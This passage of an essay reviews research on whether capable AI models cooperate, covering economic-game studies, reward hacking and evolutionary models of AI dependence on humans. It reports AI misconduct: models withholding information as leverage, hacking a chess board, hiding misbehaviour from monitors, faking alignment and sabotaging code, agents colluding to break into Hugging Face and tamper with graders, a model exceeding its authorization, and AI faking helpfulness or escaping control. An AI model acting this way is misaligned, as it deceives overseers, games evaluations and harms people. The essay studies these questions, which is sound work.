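The evidence does not settle which view is right. When text is not formatted as a conversation with an assistant, trained models usually continue it much as pretrained ones do, with no sign of hidden goals. But Marks and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message rather than answer it. In the message, the user tosses a coin to choose between a harmless probability problem and a plan to poison a city's water. The model predicted the result that led to the harmless problem 88 per cent of the time,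 and the other result only 1 per cent of the time. The pretrained version generally gave the two results about equal chances.

The Assistant's preferences had therefore affected text in which the Assistant was not speaking. The model itself may have acquired those preferences, in which case its kindness is more than a performance. Or the Assistant's traits may only carry over to other characters. Marks and colleagues also describe other research in which emotional conversations made models drift away from the Assistant's usual character, so the performance does not always last.

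Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the Assistant's character to explain most of a model's behaviour. Training after pretraining may teach the model little that is fundamentally new, and adapting an existing character is probably easier than developing new goals from scratch. They compare this to evolution, which adapted the same forelimb bones for different uses in different animals. Both reasons could weaken as developers do more training after pretraining. Programs have reached superhuman levels at chess and Go through reinforcement learning without human examples, and they play to win without taking on a character. Marks and colleagues did not notice their account becoming less accurate during 2025, when this later training expanded substantially, but they think it could in future.

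## Does training for ability weaken cooperation?

Training for ability weakens cooperation in some language models but not others. Models that reason step by step tend to be less generous in economic games played once. Across a wider range of models, however, cooperation depends more on which company trained the model than on how capable it is. Later training can also undo good conduct a model has already learned, particularly if that training rewards cheating.

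### Why the link might break

Even if a model learns a kind character from human writing, developers usually go on to give it task training, which rewards kindness only if a program checks for it. This training could remove or reverse the link seen in humans between intelligence and kindness. If it raises ability without changing kindness, the link would disappear, because stronger models would be no kinder than weaker ones. But task training might also reduce kindness, for example by rewarding single-minded pursuit of a goal, and then stronger models would be less kind.

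Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, are a good place to look for either effect because developers give them a great deal of task training. If task training reduces kindness, these models should cooperate less than similar models that had less of this training.

### Cooperation with and without reasoning

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, first had GPT-4o play a single-round public goods game in a group of four. Over 100 trials, it contributed 96 per cent of the time. It contributed less often when it had to work through intermediate steps first, and only 33 per cent of the time with 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first decision reduced contributions by 58 per cent.

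Task training can't explain these falls, because GPT-4o's parameters stayed the same and only the amount of deliberation changed. GPT-4o also wrote the lists of steps itself, and one ended with the instruction to "ensure self-interest". A model that sets itself this aim will naturally keep its money, so part of the fall may come from how GPT-4o interpreted the exercise.

Li and Shirado then compared four pairs of models. Both models in a pair came from the same developer, but only one used explicit reasoning. The first number in each cell of the table is for the model without reasoning. The dictator game column shows the average share of the money the model gave away, and the other columns show how often it cooperated in 100 trials.

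| Models | Dictator game | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 50%, 42% | 95, 16 | 96, 20 |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 47%, 30% | 96, 3 | 100, 2 |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 49%, 28% | 3, 0 | 23, 0 |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same with extended thinking | 41%, 32% | 100, 96 | 99, 93 |

Reasoning was associated with less generosity in every comparison, which Li and Shirado liken to Rand's finding that deliberation makes people less cooperative when cooperation can't benefit them. But the size of the effect varied greatly. Turning on extended thinking hardly changed how often the same Claude model cooperated, and DeepSeek-V3 almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma even without explicit reasoning. How selfish a model becomes when it deliberates therefore seems to depend on what else its developers trained into it.

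Three further games tested whether models would pay to punish unfair behaviour. Such punishment also helps others by upholding a norm. When a player treated someone else unfairly, GPT-4o paid to punish that player in 98 of 100 trials, but the reasoning model o1 did so in only 59. Results for the other developers were mixed, and the DeepSeek and Claude reasoning models punished more than their non-reasoning counterparts in two of the three games.

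Groups of models that reasoned selfishly earned less. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play the public goods game for ten rounds, telling them only that future interactions were uncertain. All-GPT-4o groups earned an average of 3,932 points, while all-o1 groups earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by contributing less, and GPT-4o gradually contributed less too.

More intelligent people learned to cooperate in the repeated games that Sofianos and colleagues ran, because cooperating earned them more. The o1 groups did not learn to, and contributed only about 20 per cent of the time throughout. However, Sofianos and colleagues used two-player games. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a group of four, because a player who punishes one free rider by no longer contributing also hurts the two who contributed.

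Other researchers let models spend resources on rewarding contributors or penalising free riders. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B, which has no explicit reasoning, contributed about 18.7 of its 20 tokens on average, while OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini contributed about 5.4. This fits the pattern, but the two models differ in many ways besides reasoning.

### When helping is free

A model might treat these games as maths problems. If the instructions list options and points, defecting is the correct way to score the most. A model that defects for this reason hasn't necessarily become less cooperative, just as a kind person can bankrupt her friends at Monopoly without becoming less kind.

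*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested models in a setting where this explanation should not apply. Ten copies of one model worked alongside each other for 20 rounds. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of them held by other copies. A public directory listed who had what, and the copies could ask one another for information and send it. There was no penalty for sending information, and the sender kept it too. Every copy had instructions to maximise the group's total revenue and to cooperate with the others.

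A copy that asks for information in one round can finish the task in the next, so copies that cooperate perfectly should complete about 10 × 2 × 20/2 = 200 tasks. A simple program that always asked, sent and submitted completed 204. Since helping required no sacrifice, this was an easier test of kindness than the economic games.

To find out why models fell short, Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time. In one version, a program made all the requests, so a low score suggested that models weren't sending information. In the other, a program answered all the requests, so a low score suggested that they weren't asking for the right things or weren't submitting finished work. The table shows the tasks completed as a percentage of the simple program's total.

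| Model | Ordinary play | Program makes requests | Program sends information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 71% | 76% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 could do the work, since it reached 95 per cent when a program sent the information, but it did very badly when it had to send information to others. Plans to withhold information or use it as leverage appeared in 39 per cent of its private reasoning entries, and in none of those from Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4. Its reasoning described one piece of information as "a great bargaining chip", although there was nothing to bargain for. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that such reasoning may justify a choice rather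 than cause it.

When senders earned a bonus worth a tenth of a task for each piece of information they sent, o3's output almost tripled. The same bonus made little difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro's output and slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. Spelling out the best procedure raised o3's output by 83 per cent. o3 was instructed to share and the payoffs gave it no reason not to, but it often shared only when it was rewarded for sharing, so it can't simply have been following its instructions and the payoffs.

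The evidence is less clear that o3 was less willing to help than its weaker relative, o3-mini. In ordinary play, o3-mini completed three times as many tasks as o3 and answered 95 per cent of the requests it received. But when a program made the requests, o3-mini did almost as badly as o3. Automatic requests should have made the work easier, so the constant stream of them may have affected o3-mini in some other way, and the low scores in this version may not reflect only unwillingness.

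Yadav and colleagues also compared performance with ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. The correlation was only 0.16. But with eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate link in either direction. The experiment shows that a capable model can be uncooperative, but not that ability makes models less cooperative. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong reasoning model, shared almost everything.

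### Comparing developers

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Ten were cooperation games, including versions of the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the instructions gave the number in advance. Random letters stood for the options so that words such as "cooperate" could not influence the models' choices.

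The models were about equally good at coordinating with a partner and competing in auctions, but they differed widely in how often they cooperated. OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano cooperated 1.5 per cent of the time and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 71.5 per cent. People cooperate in about 37 per cent of prisoner's dilemmas played once, according to research Affonso cites. The table lists the smaller and larger models of three developers, with older models first.

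| Developer | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini 50.3%, GPT-4.1 Mini 38.5%, GPT-5 Mini 6.3% | GPT-4.1 53.7%, GPT-5.3 23.0%, GPT-5.4 48.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash 8.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.5%, Gemini 3 Flash 56.8% | Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 35.7% |
| Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 39.8% | Claude Sonnet 4.5 69.0%, Opus 4.5 70.4%, Sonnet 4.6 70.9%, Opus 4.6 71.5% |

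Cooperation fell steadily across OpenAI's small models and rose across Google's, although both companies were making their models more capable. Ability alone can't explain both trends. Neither trend reliably predicts how much the next model will cooperate, since GPT-5.4 cooperated twice as often as GPT-5.3, and Gemini 3.1 Pro cooperated much less than Gemini 3 Pro.

Affonso reports that a model's developer accounts for more of the variation in cooperation than its size, generation or reasoning ability, but did not test this formally because each developer had so few models. The finding fits Myers and Everett's view that developers' deliberate efforts explain much of the agreement between capable models and human morality. Affonso's finding is most convincing for Anthropic, whose four larger models are within three percentage points of one another. OpenAI's models range from 1.5 to 53.7 per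 cent, so knowing that a model is from OpenAI helps little in predicting its behaviour.

Explicit reasoning made little difference in these games. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 39.3 per cent of the time with reasoning and 39.8 per cent without, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 26.5 and 28.5 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 cooperated slightly more than DeepSeek-V3, the reverse of Li and Shirado's result. One possible reason is that the games were repeated, so reasoning about later rounds could lead a model to cooperate for its own benefit. Similarly, deliberation did not significantly reduce strategic cooperation in Rand's studies of people.

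Anthropic's larger models cooperated much more than its small one, Haiku, as we would expect if the human link between intelligence and prosociality held among them. But the comparison is not quite fair, because the larger models played only against simple programs with fixed strategies, such as tit for tat, whereas Haiku also played against other small models, many of them selfish. Haiku's partners had cooperated in the previous round about 50 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for Opus 4.6's partners.

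A rough correction is possible, because Affonso also reports how each model responded to its partner's last move. Haiku cooperated 68.5 per cent of the time after a partner cooperated and 5.1 per cent after a partner defected. If its partners had cooperated as often as those of Opus 4.6, its rate after the first round would have been about

0.72 × 68.5 + 0.28 × 5.1 ≈ 51 per cent,

instead of 37. The same calculation for Opus 4.6 gives 68 per cent. Different partners could therefore explain a little under half of the gap. The correction is imperfect, since a partner playing tit for tat cooperates more with a model that cooperates more.

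A model's results can also vary between experiments, so a single game is a poor measure of its character. Llama-3.3-70B, which contributed nearly all its tokens in the game with rewards and penalties, cooperated only 20 per cent of the time here. It cooperated more often after a partner defected (22 per cent) than after a partner cooperated (14 per cent), which is not a sensible strategy.

### The last round

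The final round of a game helps distinguish a cooperative disposition from strategic cooperation. A model that knows a round is the last can't gain anything from its partner later by cooperating. If both players in a ten-round game expect defection in round ten, they have no future cooperation to protect in round nine either, and the same reasoning, called backward induction, applies back to round one. Purely strategic cooperation should therefore stop by the final round at the latest. The table shows how often some of Affonso's models cooperated at the beginning and end of ten-round games.

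| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-4.1 almost always defected as soon as their partner could no longer respond. They cooperated more than half the time overall, which may make them look kinder than they are. In their written reasoning, the Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation up to round nine, then turned to strategy and defection in round ten.

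Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 cooperated in more than half of final rounds, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people in similar games. This is the best evidence from these experiments that a language model has something like a cooperative disposition. Affonso mentions another possibility, that the models were not inclined to apply backward induction. Researchers could test this by asking the models, just before the last move, whether cooperating could still benefit them.

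Even if these models have a cooperative disposition, it extends mainly to partners who cooperate with them. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93 per cent of the time after its partner cooperated but only 4.5 per cent of the time after its partner defected. This helps explain why it didn't cooperate in every final round, since some of the programs it played against had just defected. The evidence is also limited, because each larger model played each game only once against each program, which gave Opus 4.6 72 cooperation games.

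Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 were among the strongest models in the experiment, yet one defected in every final round and the other usually cooperated. Highly capable models can evidently do either. None of these experiments includes the stronger models released since.

### Learning to cheat

Task training could do more damage when a model earns the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a coding model might make its program stop before the tests run and report that they all passed, in which case the training directly rewards dishonesty.

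Several experiments have found models breaking rules to reach a goal. Brennan, Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Alignment by Socialization*, mention reasoning models that sometimes edited the board after failing to beat a chess program by normal means. They also cite an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for misbehaviour visible in its written reasoning. Under enough pressure, the model kept misbehaving but learned to hide it.

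Learning to cheat can also lead a model to misbehave in other ways. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a pretrained model information about how to cheat on coding tests, then trained it on coding tasks that Anthropic uses to train its real models. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to do things the training had not rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' aims, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code, including the researchers' own.

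In the insecure-code experiments, researchers had already found that a narrow fault can spread in this way, but they had chosen harmful examples on purpose. Here the model learned by itself that cheating was rewarded in tasks meant to make it a better programmer. Ordinary feedback training later made it behave well in conversations but not in tasks where it acted on its own.

What the training implied about the model's character seems to matter more than the cheating itself. When MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still learned to cheat, but its other behaviour did not deteriorate in the same way, as the account by Marks and colleagues would predict. Developers can therefore limit the damage by closing the loopholes or by changing what cheating implies about the model's character.

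A model can also harm others by obeying its user. Affonso cites research in which language models complied with 79 to 98 per cent of requests to act dishonestly on someone's behalf, while people complied with 42 per cent. Training a model to do whatever its user asks may therefore make it more useful to the user but less considerate of everyone else.

### How long does good conduct last?

Brennan and colleagues use a mathematical model to study what happens when an agent learns good conduct from people and then trains in a setting that rewards only finished tasks. Suppose that an assistant can either send a confidential report to someone who urgently wants it or refuse to. After each such request, the environment rewards one of the two actions, and the agent keeps count. In the simplest version, it sends the report with probability

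p = (1 + k)/(2 + n),

where n is the number of requests so far and k is the number of times the environment rewarded sending the report. Brennan and colleagues call this process socialization when the rewards come from people.

If people have rewarded refusal 100 times in a row, p is 1/102, or about 1 per cent. Developers then move the agent to a sandbox, a test environment in which a program rewards it every time for sending the report. After m requests there,

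p = (1 + m)/(102 + m).

This reaches 11 per cent after 12 requests and 50 per cent after 100. Reversing the agent's usual behaviour in the sandbox therefore takes as many requests as people took to teach it.

The first breach comes much sooner. If somebody checks one decision at each request, a breach becomes more likely than not after about

√(2 × 100 × ln 2) ≈ 12 requests.

The time to the first breach grows with the square root of the agent's experience with people, so ten times as much experience delays it only about threefold, to 37 requests. A company that runs 100 copies of the agent and checks them all has a 63 per cent chance of seeing at least one breach on the first request.

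This agent never forgets anything, but one that gives more weight to recent experience loses its good conduct much faster. If each request moves p a tenth of the way towards the action just rewarded, seven requests in the sandbox raise p above one half, however long people spent teaching the agent.

A fixed penalty for breaking rules is also an incomplete solution, because an agent that weighs the penalty against the value of the task becomes more likely to break the rule as the task becomes more valuable. It might refuse to send the report to a curious colleague but send it to a client when a multimillion-dollar deal is at stake. An absolute ban avoids this, but then the agent can't learn from cases where the ban was a mistake.

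Brennan and colleagues also trained small neural networks, first on rewards that represented human judgements and then in a sandbox. Some networks kept training on their whole history, while others trained only on the newest example. A network that predicted which action would earn the reward and trained on its whole history broke the rules 12 per cent of the time after 21 sandbox examples of each situation. Similar networks that trained only on the newest example broke the rules more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four examples of each.

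These networks had only two or three inputs, and nobody has yet run the equivalent experiment on a language model. Language models might change quickly, since Wang and colleagues needed very little training to reverse a model's misalignment. If good conduct is as easy to remove as bad conduct, developers who finish with task training could undo much of their earlier work. They could instead mix examples that reward good conduct into task training, as in the training of the networks with a full history.

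### Stronger models in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI evaluated roughly 1,200 AI agents on separate cybersecurity tasks. According to Brennan and colleagues, the agents discovered that they could all reach the same software registry, turned it into a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then helped break into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An independent investigation found that much of their activity aimed to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them.

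We would expect this behaviour if task training teaches agents to care about scores, though Brennan and colleagues point out that the incident doesn't show how the agents came to behave this way. The investigation also found that some agents refused to take part, and some helped others with no benefit to themselves. The agents could therefore cooperate a good deal, but much of their cooperation was with one another and at the expense of people. Hendrycks expects cooperation among advanced AIs to look like this, and McCluskey's doubts about Sumner's argument are similar.

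In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to the public in October. It did so because the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026).

Both cases are evidence against the idea that models learn restraint simply by becoming more capable, but neither shows that stronger models are less willing than weaker ones to respect limits. A weaker model might be just as willing to exceed its authority but go unnoticed because it lacks the skill to break into anything. To separate willingness from skill, researchers would have to give strong and weak models the same opportunities to overstep, all easy enough for the weak models to take.

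People noticed the problem with GPT-6.1 Astra and held the model back, much as dog breeders in Boudry and Friederich's analogy refuse to breed from animals that bite. Developers can hold a model back in this way only if it misbehaves during testing. A model that cooperated until the final round, as Gemini 3 Pro did, would pass any test it did not identify as the last.

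## Could dependence on humans recreate the cause?

AI systems depend on people, who decide which ones to build, buy and keep. This could work like the partner choice that may have made our ancestors both able and kind, in which case premise 4 would be false. In a mathematical model, dependence can favour helping humans, but only while people accurately reward real help and AI can't easily manage without them. Even then, AIs might cooperate mainly with one another.

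### People as choosers

Competition between AI products works rather like social selection. A company that sees customers leaving for a rival's assistant will train its next version differently. Feedback training puts similar pressure on a single model by rewarding the answers judges prefer. Ability alone isn't enough to please customers or judges. For example, someone settling her late father's estate needs an assistant that understands inheritance tax and doesn't lie to her about it.

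*Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) tested whether people choose artificial partners for both qualities. Participants played a game called Coins, in which two players collect coins of two colours. In the standard version, a player earns one point for any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two. Each player gains by taking every coin, but both score higher if each takes only their own colour.

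The researchers trained artificial agents to play. Some earned rewards only for their own points, while others also earned them for a fair balance between their points and their partner's. The researchers then made one agent of each kind clumsy by replacing about half its moves. People preferred both fairer agents to both selfish ones. Of the selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one, presumably because it took fewer of their coins.

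In a later experiment, 301 people played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Their impressions of its warmth and competence predicted this choice better than their scores did. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) also found that people consistently preferred some AI teammates to others, picking the least popular one in only 20 to 23 per cent of pairings. These choices resemble the partner choice that Tomasello and colleagues describe among early hunters.

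However, people may reward a good artificial partner less than a good human one. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) describes a "machine penalty", meaning that people often cooperate less with a partner they know is artificial. In one experiment it reviews, cooperative bots were worse at getting people to cooperate when people knew they were bots.

Customers also choose assistants for their own benefit, which may come at someone else's expense. The same review notes that people find it easier to be dishonest through a machine, which may carry out instructions a human would refuse. A landlord who wants to deceive his tenants has a reason to choose an assistant that will write a misleading letter. The tenants have no say in which assistant he uses, whereas anyone he cheated in an ancestral camp could have refused to hunt with him or his helper.

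### Learning among other learners

Developers could also try to recreate the social side of ancestral life directly. *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin et al., 2024) proposes training AI in groups, though to increase ability rather than kindness. A learner alone in a small, unchanging world soon settles into repeating whatever works, but other learners keep changing the world, so there is always something new to learn. Playing against copies of itself also ensures that a learner always has a beatable opponent, whereas a chess beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so never find out what works.

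Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think that pure contests eventually stop teaching players anything new. They therefore want agents to form lasting relationships that let them recognise one another, return favours and build coalitions. If such relationships made agents cleverer and rewarded reliable partners, they could be a common cause of intelligence and prosociality. But they would also reward agents for cheating without getting caught, as in Byrne and Whiten's account of Machiavellian intelligence.

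Interacting with others may not be enough to make agents prosocial. The Coins agents all learned by playing against copies of themselves, but those rewarded only for their own points never learned that both players would gain by leaving each other's coins alone. The agents with the added social reward did. McKee and colleagues had to build in concern for the other player, which is the trait that group life would have needed to produce.

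Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues point out that animals don't start from nothing either. In mammals, hormones released during birth and nursing attach mothers to their young, and friendships and pair bonds build on the same system. This fits Byrnes's view that human kindness depends on innate drives. But one game and one learning method can't show that groups of selfish learners never become cooperative, and tit for tat did evolve in simulations by McNally and colleagues. Success in a simulation also might not carry over to ordinary use, as *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026) warns, citing earlier research.

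Very close dependence can even increase cooperation while reducing intelligence. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that social mammals living in groups with closer kinship are less aggressive and have smaller brains. Social insects with specialised castes also have reduced brains. A tightly knit group can control less intelligent members more easily, and an intelligent member that works for itself is a threat. AI developers, however, would presumably keep raising ability whatever traits their training groups favoured.

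### A rule for helping humans

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, use a mathematical model to study when natural selection among AI systems would favour helping people. Their basic unit is an instance, a fixed amount of computing power running one copy of a model. Instances that share inherited tendencies, such as those of one model family, form a lineage. A generation is one cycle of training and release, which takes a few months to a year. An instance's offspring are the instances its earnings pay for in the next cycle.

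In each cycle, an instance either serves humans, which uses some of its resources, or spends all its resources on replicating itself. Lo and Zhao call these actions aligned and self-directed. Occasionally a shock, such as a failure of shared software or power, hits a whole lineage at once, and its instances need somebody to restore them.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| f | Share of a lineage's instances that take the aligned action |
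| m | Offspring of a self-directed instance in a normal cycle, before any reward |
| c | Cost of the aligned action, as a fraction of m |
| p | Probability of a shock in any cycle |
| h_H | Offspring an instance gains after a shock if humans restore it |
| h_A | Offspring an instance has after a shock through its lineage's own efforts |
| B | Reward from humans in a normal cycle, as a fraction of m |
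| s | Targeting accuracy, the probability that humans restore or reward an aligned instance |
| r | 2s − 1 |

Humans mistakenly restore or reward a self-directed instance with probability 1 − s. The coefficient r is the difference between s and 1 − s, so it is 1 if humans never make mistakes and 0 if they choose at random. On average, an instance has the following number of offspring.

| Action | After a shock | In a normal cycle |
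|---|---|---|
| Aligned | s × h_H + h_A | m(1 − c + sB) |
| Self-directed | (1 − s) × h_H + h_A | m(1 + (1 − s)B) |

In a normal cycle, helping pays for itself if sB − c is at least (1 − s)B, which simplifies to

rB ≥ c.

If humans target rewards at helpers better than chance, helpers also do better after a shock, so selection favours a fully aligned lineage. The condition resembles Hamilton's rule, with targeting (r) in place of relatedness. If helping reduces an instance's offspring by 10 per cent and the reward increases them by 20 per cent, r must be at least 0.5, so humans must reward 75 per cent of helpers and no more than 25 per cent of the others.

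If humans choose at random, selection never favours helping them, however much AI needs them. A hunter who nurses his only partner back to health regains a hunting partner, while his rivals in other camps gain nothing. But an AI lineage that keeps human engineers healthy also helps every competing lineage that relies on them to repair its computers. The lineage that cares for the engineers therefore gains no advantage over the others unless the engineers help it more in return.

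### If humans only repair

Suppose humans give no rewards in normal cycles (B = 0) and only restore instances after shocks. Helping then always costs something in normal times, but it can still pay as insurance. Selection favours the lineage with the highest long-run growth rate, which is

p × log[(1 − s)h_H + h_A + f × r × h_H] + (1 − p) × log[m(1 − fc)].

For s above one half, the share of aligned instances that gives the fastest growth is

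f = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/r − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/r,

where any result below 0 counts as 0 and any result above 1 counts as 1. The first term is the value of the insurance. The other two reduce it, because some self-directed instances get human help by mistake and because a lineage that can restore itself has less need of that help.

Suppose a shock comes once every 50 cycles on average (p = 0.02) and helping reduces an instance's offspring by a tenth (c = 0.1).

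| Conditions | Calculation | Aligned share |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect targeting, no self-restoration | 0.02/0.1 | 0.20 |
| Targeting accuracy of 0.9, no self-restoration | 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.1/0.8 | 0.08 |
| Perfect targeting, self-restoration a tenth of human capacity | 0.20 − 0.98 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Targeting accuracy of 0.9, self-restoration a tenth of human capacity | 0.20 − 0.1225 − 0.1225, which is below 0 | 0 |

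In the first case, a lineage with no helpers would die out at the first shock, while one with only helpers would survive every shock but lose a tenth of its offspring in each cycle between shocks. After 50 cycles that include one shock, a lineage with 20 per cent helpers would be about 13 times as large as one with only helpers.

Even under ideal conditions, four out of five instances do nothing for people, and either of two modest defects is enough to stop the rest from helping. If AI can't restore itself at all, helping disappears once targeting accuracy falls to about 86 per cent. With perfect targeting, helping also disappears once AI can restore itself about a fifth as well as humans can.

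A 20 per cent share might not be enough to keep humanity going. Lo and Zhao assume that aligned activity increases human population growth and self-directed activity reduces it. If AI's influence can grow without limit, humans survive in the long run only if the aligned share exceeds

harm/(benefit + harm),

where benefit and harm are the effects of the two kinds of activity. With a share of 0.20, aligned activity must do more than four times as much good as an equal amount of self-directed activity does harm.

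Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values for the shock rate, the cost and the other inputs. Without normal rewards or self-restoration, the aligned share was large enough in only 2.4 per cent of them. With rewards worth 20 per cent of an instance's normal offspring, the figure rose to 36.4 per cent. Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration, so these figures are not probabilities that humanity will survive. But they suggest that regular payment for help favours alignment more than rescue after a disaster does. Since people already pay for AI in normal times, the condition rB ≥ c probably describes today's market better than the case without rewards.

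### How far to trust the model

Nobody knows how often the shocks in the model happen, and Lo and Zhao say there is no record of the right kind of failures to estimate p from. Their results describe where selection would eventually lead, which can take a long time to reach. In simulations that began just after human control ended, AI populations typically took between 12 and 45 human generations to come close to the share that selection favoured. The model is therefore more useful for identifying what strengthens or weakens the pressure to help than for predicting how AI will behave in 2040.

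It also assumes that instances of a lineage choose independently, so that some can help while others don't. But copies of one model share the same parameters, so they may well act alike. If they did, a lineage could not mix the two actions, and selection would favour either full alignment or none. With the same shock rate and cost as before, and perfect targeting, full alignment would win only if the lineage's ability to restore itself was below about 0.6 per cent of human capacity.

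The model describes behaviour, not motives. Its instances inherit a tendency to help and don't work out whether helping will benefit them, so their help is more like a cooperative disposition than strategic cooperation. A more capable AI might understand the arrangement and help only when humans were deciding what to restore. The same dependence would then produce only strategic cooperation.

Companies also make deliberate choices that the model leaves out. A developer could keep a kind AI model that loses money, or withdraw a popular one that misleads people.

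### Rewarding the look of kindness

In another version of the model, humans reduce how much an instance can replicate if they judge it to be self-directed. An instance can respond by really helping, by faking helpfulness, by replicating outside human control, or by carrying on as before. Suppose that really helping reduces an instance's number of offspring by 10 per cent, faking it convincingly by 15 per cent, and escaping human control by 20 per cent. Suppose also that humans misjudge real helpers and openly self-directed instances 10 per cent of the time.

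| Penalty (share of offspring lost) | Behaviour that selection favours |
|---|---|
| 10% | Carrying on as before |
| 30% | Really helping |
| 90% | Looking helpful |

Real help is the best option only when the penalty is between about 12 and 56 per cent. If the penalty is weak, an instance loses less by being penalised than by helping. If it is very strong, real helpers whom humans misjudge lose a lot, while instances that put on a display of helping avoid the penalty entirely. Making fewer mistakes widens the range of penalties that work. But if looking helpful takes less than helping, real help is not the best option at any penalty.

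This is a serious problem for the comparison between feedback training and partner choice. When someone asks about a rash, a judge can see at once whether the answer sounds sympathetic, but needs medical knowledge to tell whether it is correct. Sounding sympathetic is also easier than getting the diagnosis right. In the Coins game, by contrast, people could see their partner taking their coins.

Our ancestors lived with their partners for years, so they could usually see what happened to people who trusted a cheat. For feedback training to work as well, judges would need to find out later whether the patient recovered, and developers would need to train on that result rather than on the judges' first impressions.

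### When dependence ends

In the earlier famine example, a hunter's stake in her partner fell once she learned to hunt alone. AI could similarly become independent by using its resources to improve its own ability to recover. In Lo and Zhao's model, a lineage keeps helping as long as helping brings more restoration than self-reliance for the same resources. Once self-reliance becomes even slightly more productive, the favoured share of helpers drops to zero instead of declining gradually.

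AI can also outgrow human help without any new technology. Suppose instances restore themselves 5 per cent as well as humans restore them. If four times as many instances share the same amount of human help, each gets a quarter as much, and self-restoration rises to 20 per cent of the human contribution. In the example with perfect targeting, helping disappears at about this point. The problem arises only when help is scarce, as with engineers who can be in just one place at a time, and not when a single software repair can serve any number of copies.

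People may also stop checking whether an AI really helps. Checking takes effort, but everyone benefits from the better behaviour it encourages, including people who never check. In the model, people who check lose out to those who don't, unless they keep enough of the benefit for themselves and enough others check too. Lo and Zhao treat checking as an inherited trait, but it is unlikely to spread or disappear that way. Their point applies better to companies, which may each prefer a rival to pay for the testing. A government can avoid this by requiring all of them to pay, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that their model leaves out such institutions.

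In the model, people have some protection while AI relies entirely on them for restoration. If the human population fell, people would restore fewer instances after each shock, so the AI population would shrink and do less harm. AI therefore can't drive humanity to extinction in this version of the model, though it could still make people's lives much worse.

Human kindness has partly outlasted the conditions that favoured it. People who no longer need allies to hunt with still feel guilty about cheating strangers. This may be partly because selection is slow and few generations have passed since people lived in small bands. Lo and Zhao estimate that 25 to 120 AI generations fit into one human generation. If helpful AI instances leave 5 per cent fewer successors in each cycle and people help AI indiscriminately, the ratio of helpful to self-directed instances falls to about 8 per cent of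 its starting value after 50 cycles. These lineages would lose their good conduct once their surroundings stopped rewarding it, as the agents did in the socialization model that Brennan and colleagues studied.

An AI that already valued its own kindness might resist this change, as one of Soares's commenters argued, and might refuse to train a less kind successor. Dependence would then have to last only until AI valued its own kindness. The model doesn't produce such an agent, though, because its instances have no views about their descendants.

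### Who would be included?

Even if dependence made AI cooperative, AI might not cooperate with humans. In *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?*, McCluskey splits Sumner's expectation into two claims. He thinks it more than 90 per cent likely that the entities that dominate the world will cooperate, partly because their ethics are at least as advanced as ours. He is much less confident that humans will be among those they cooperate with.

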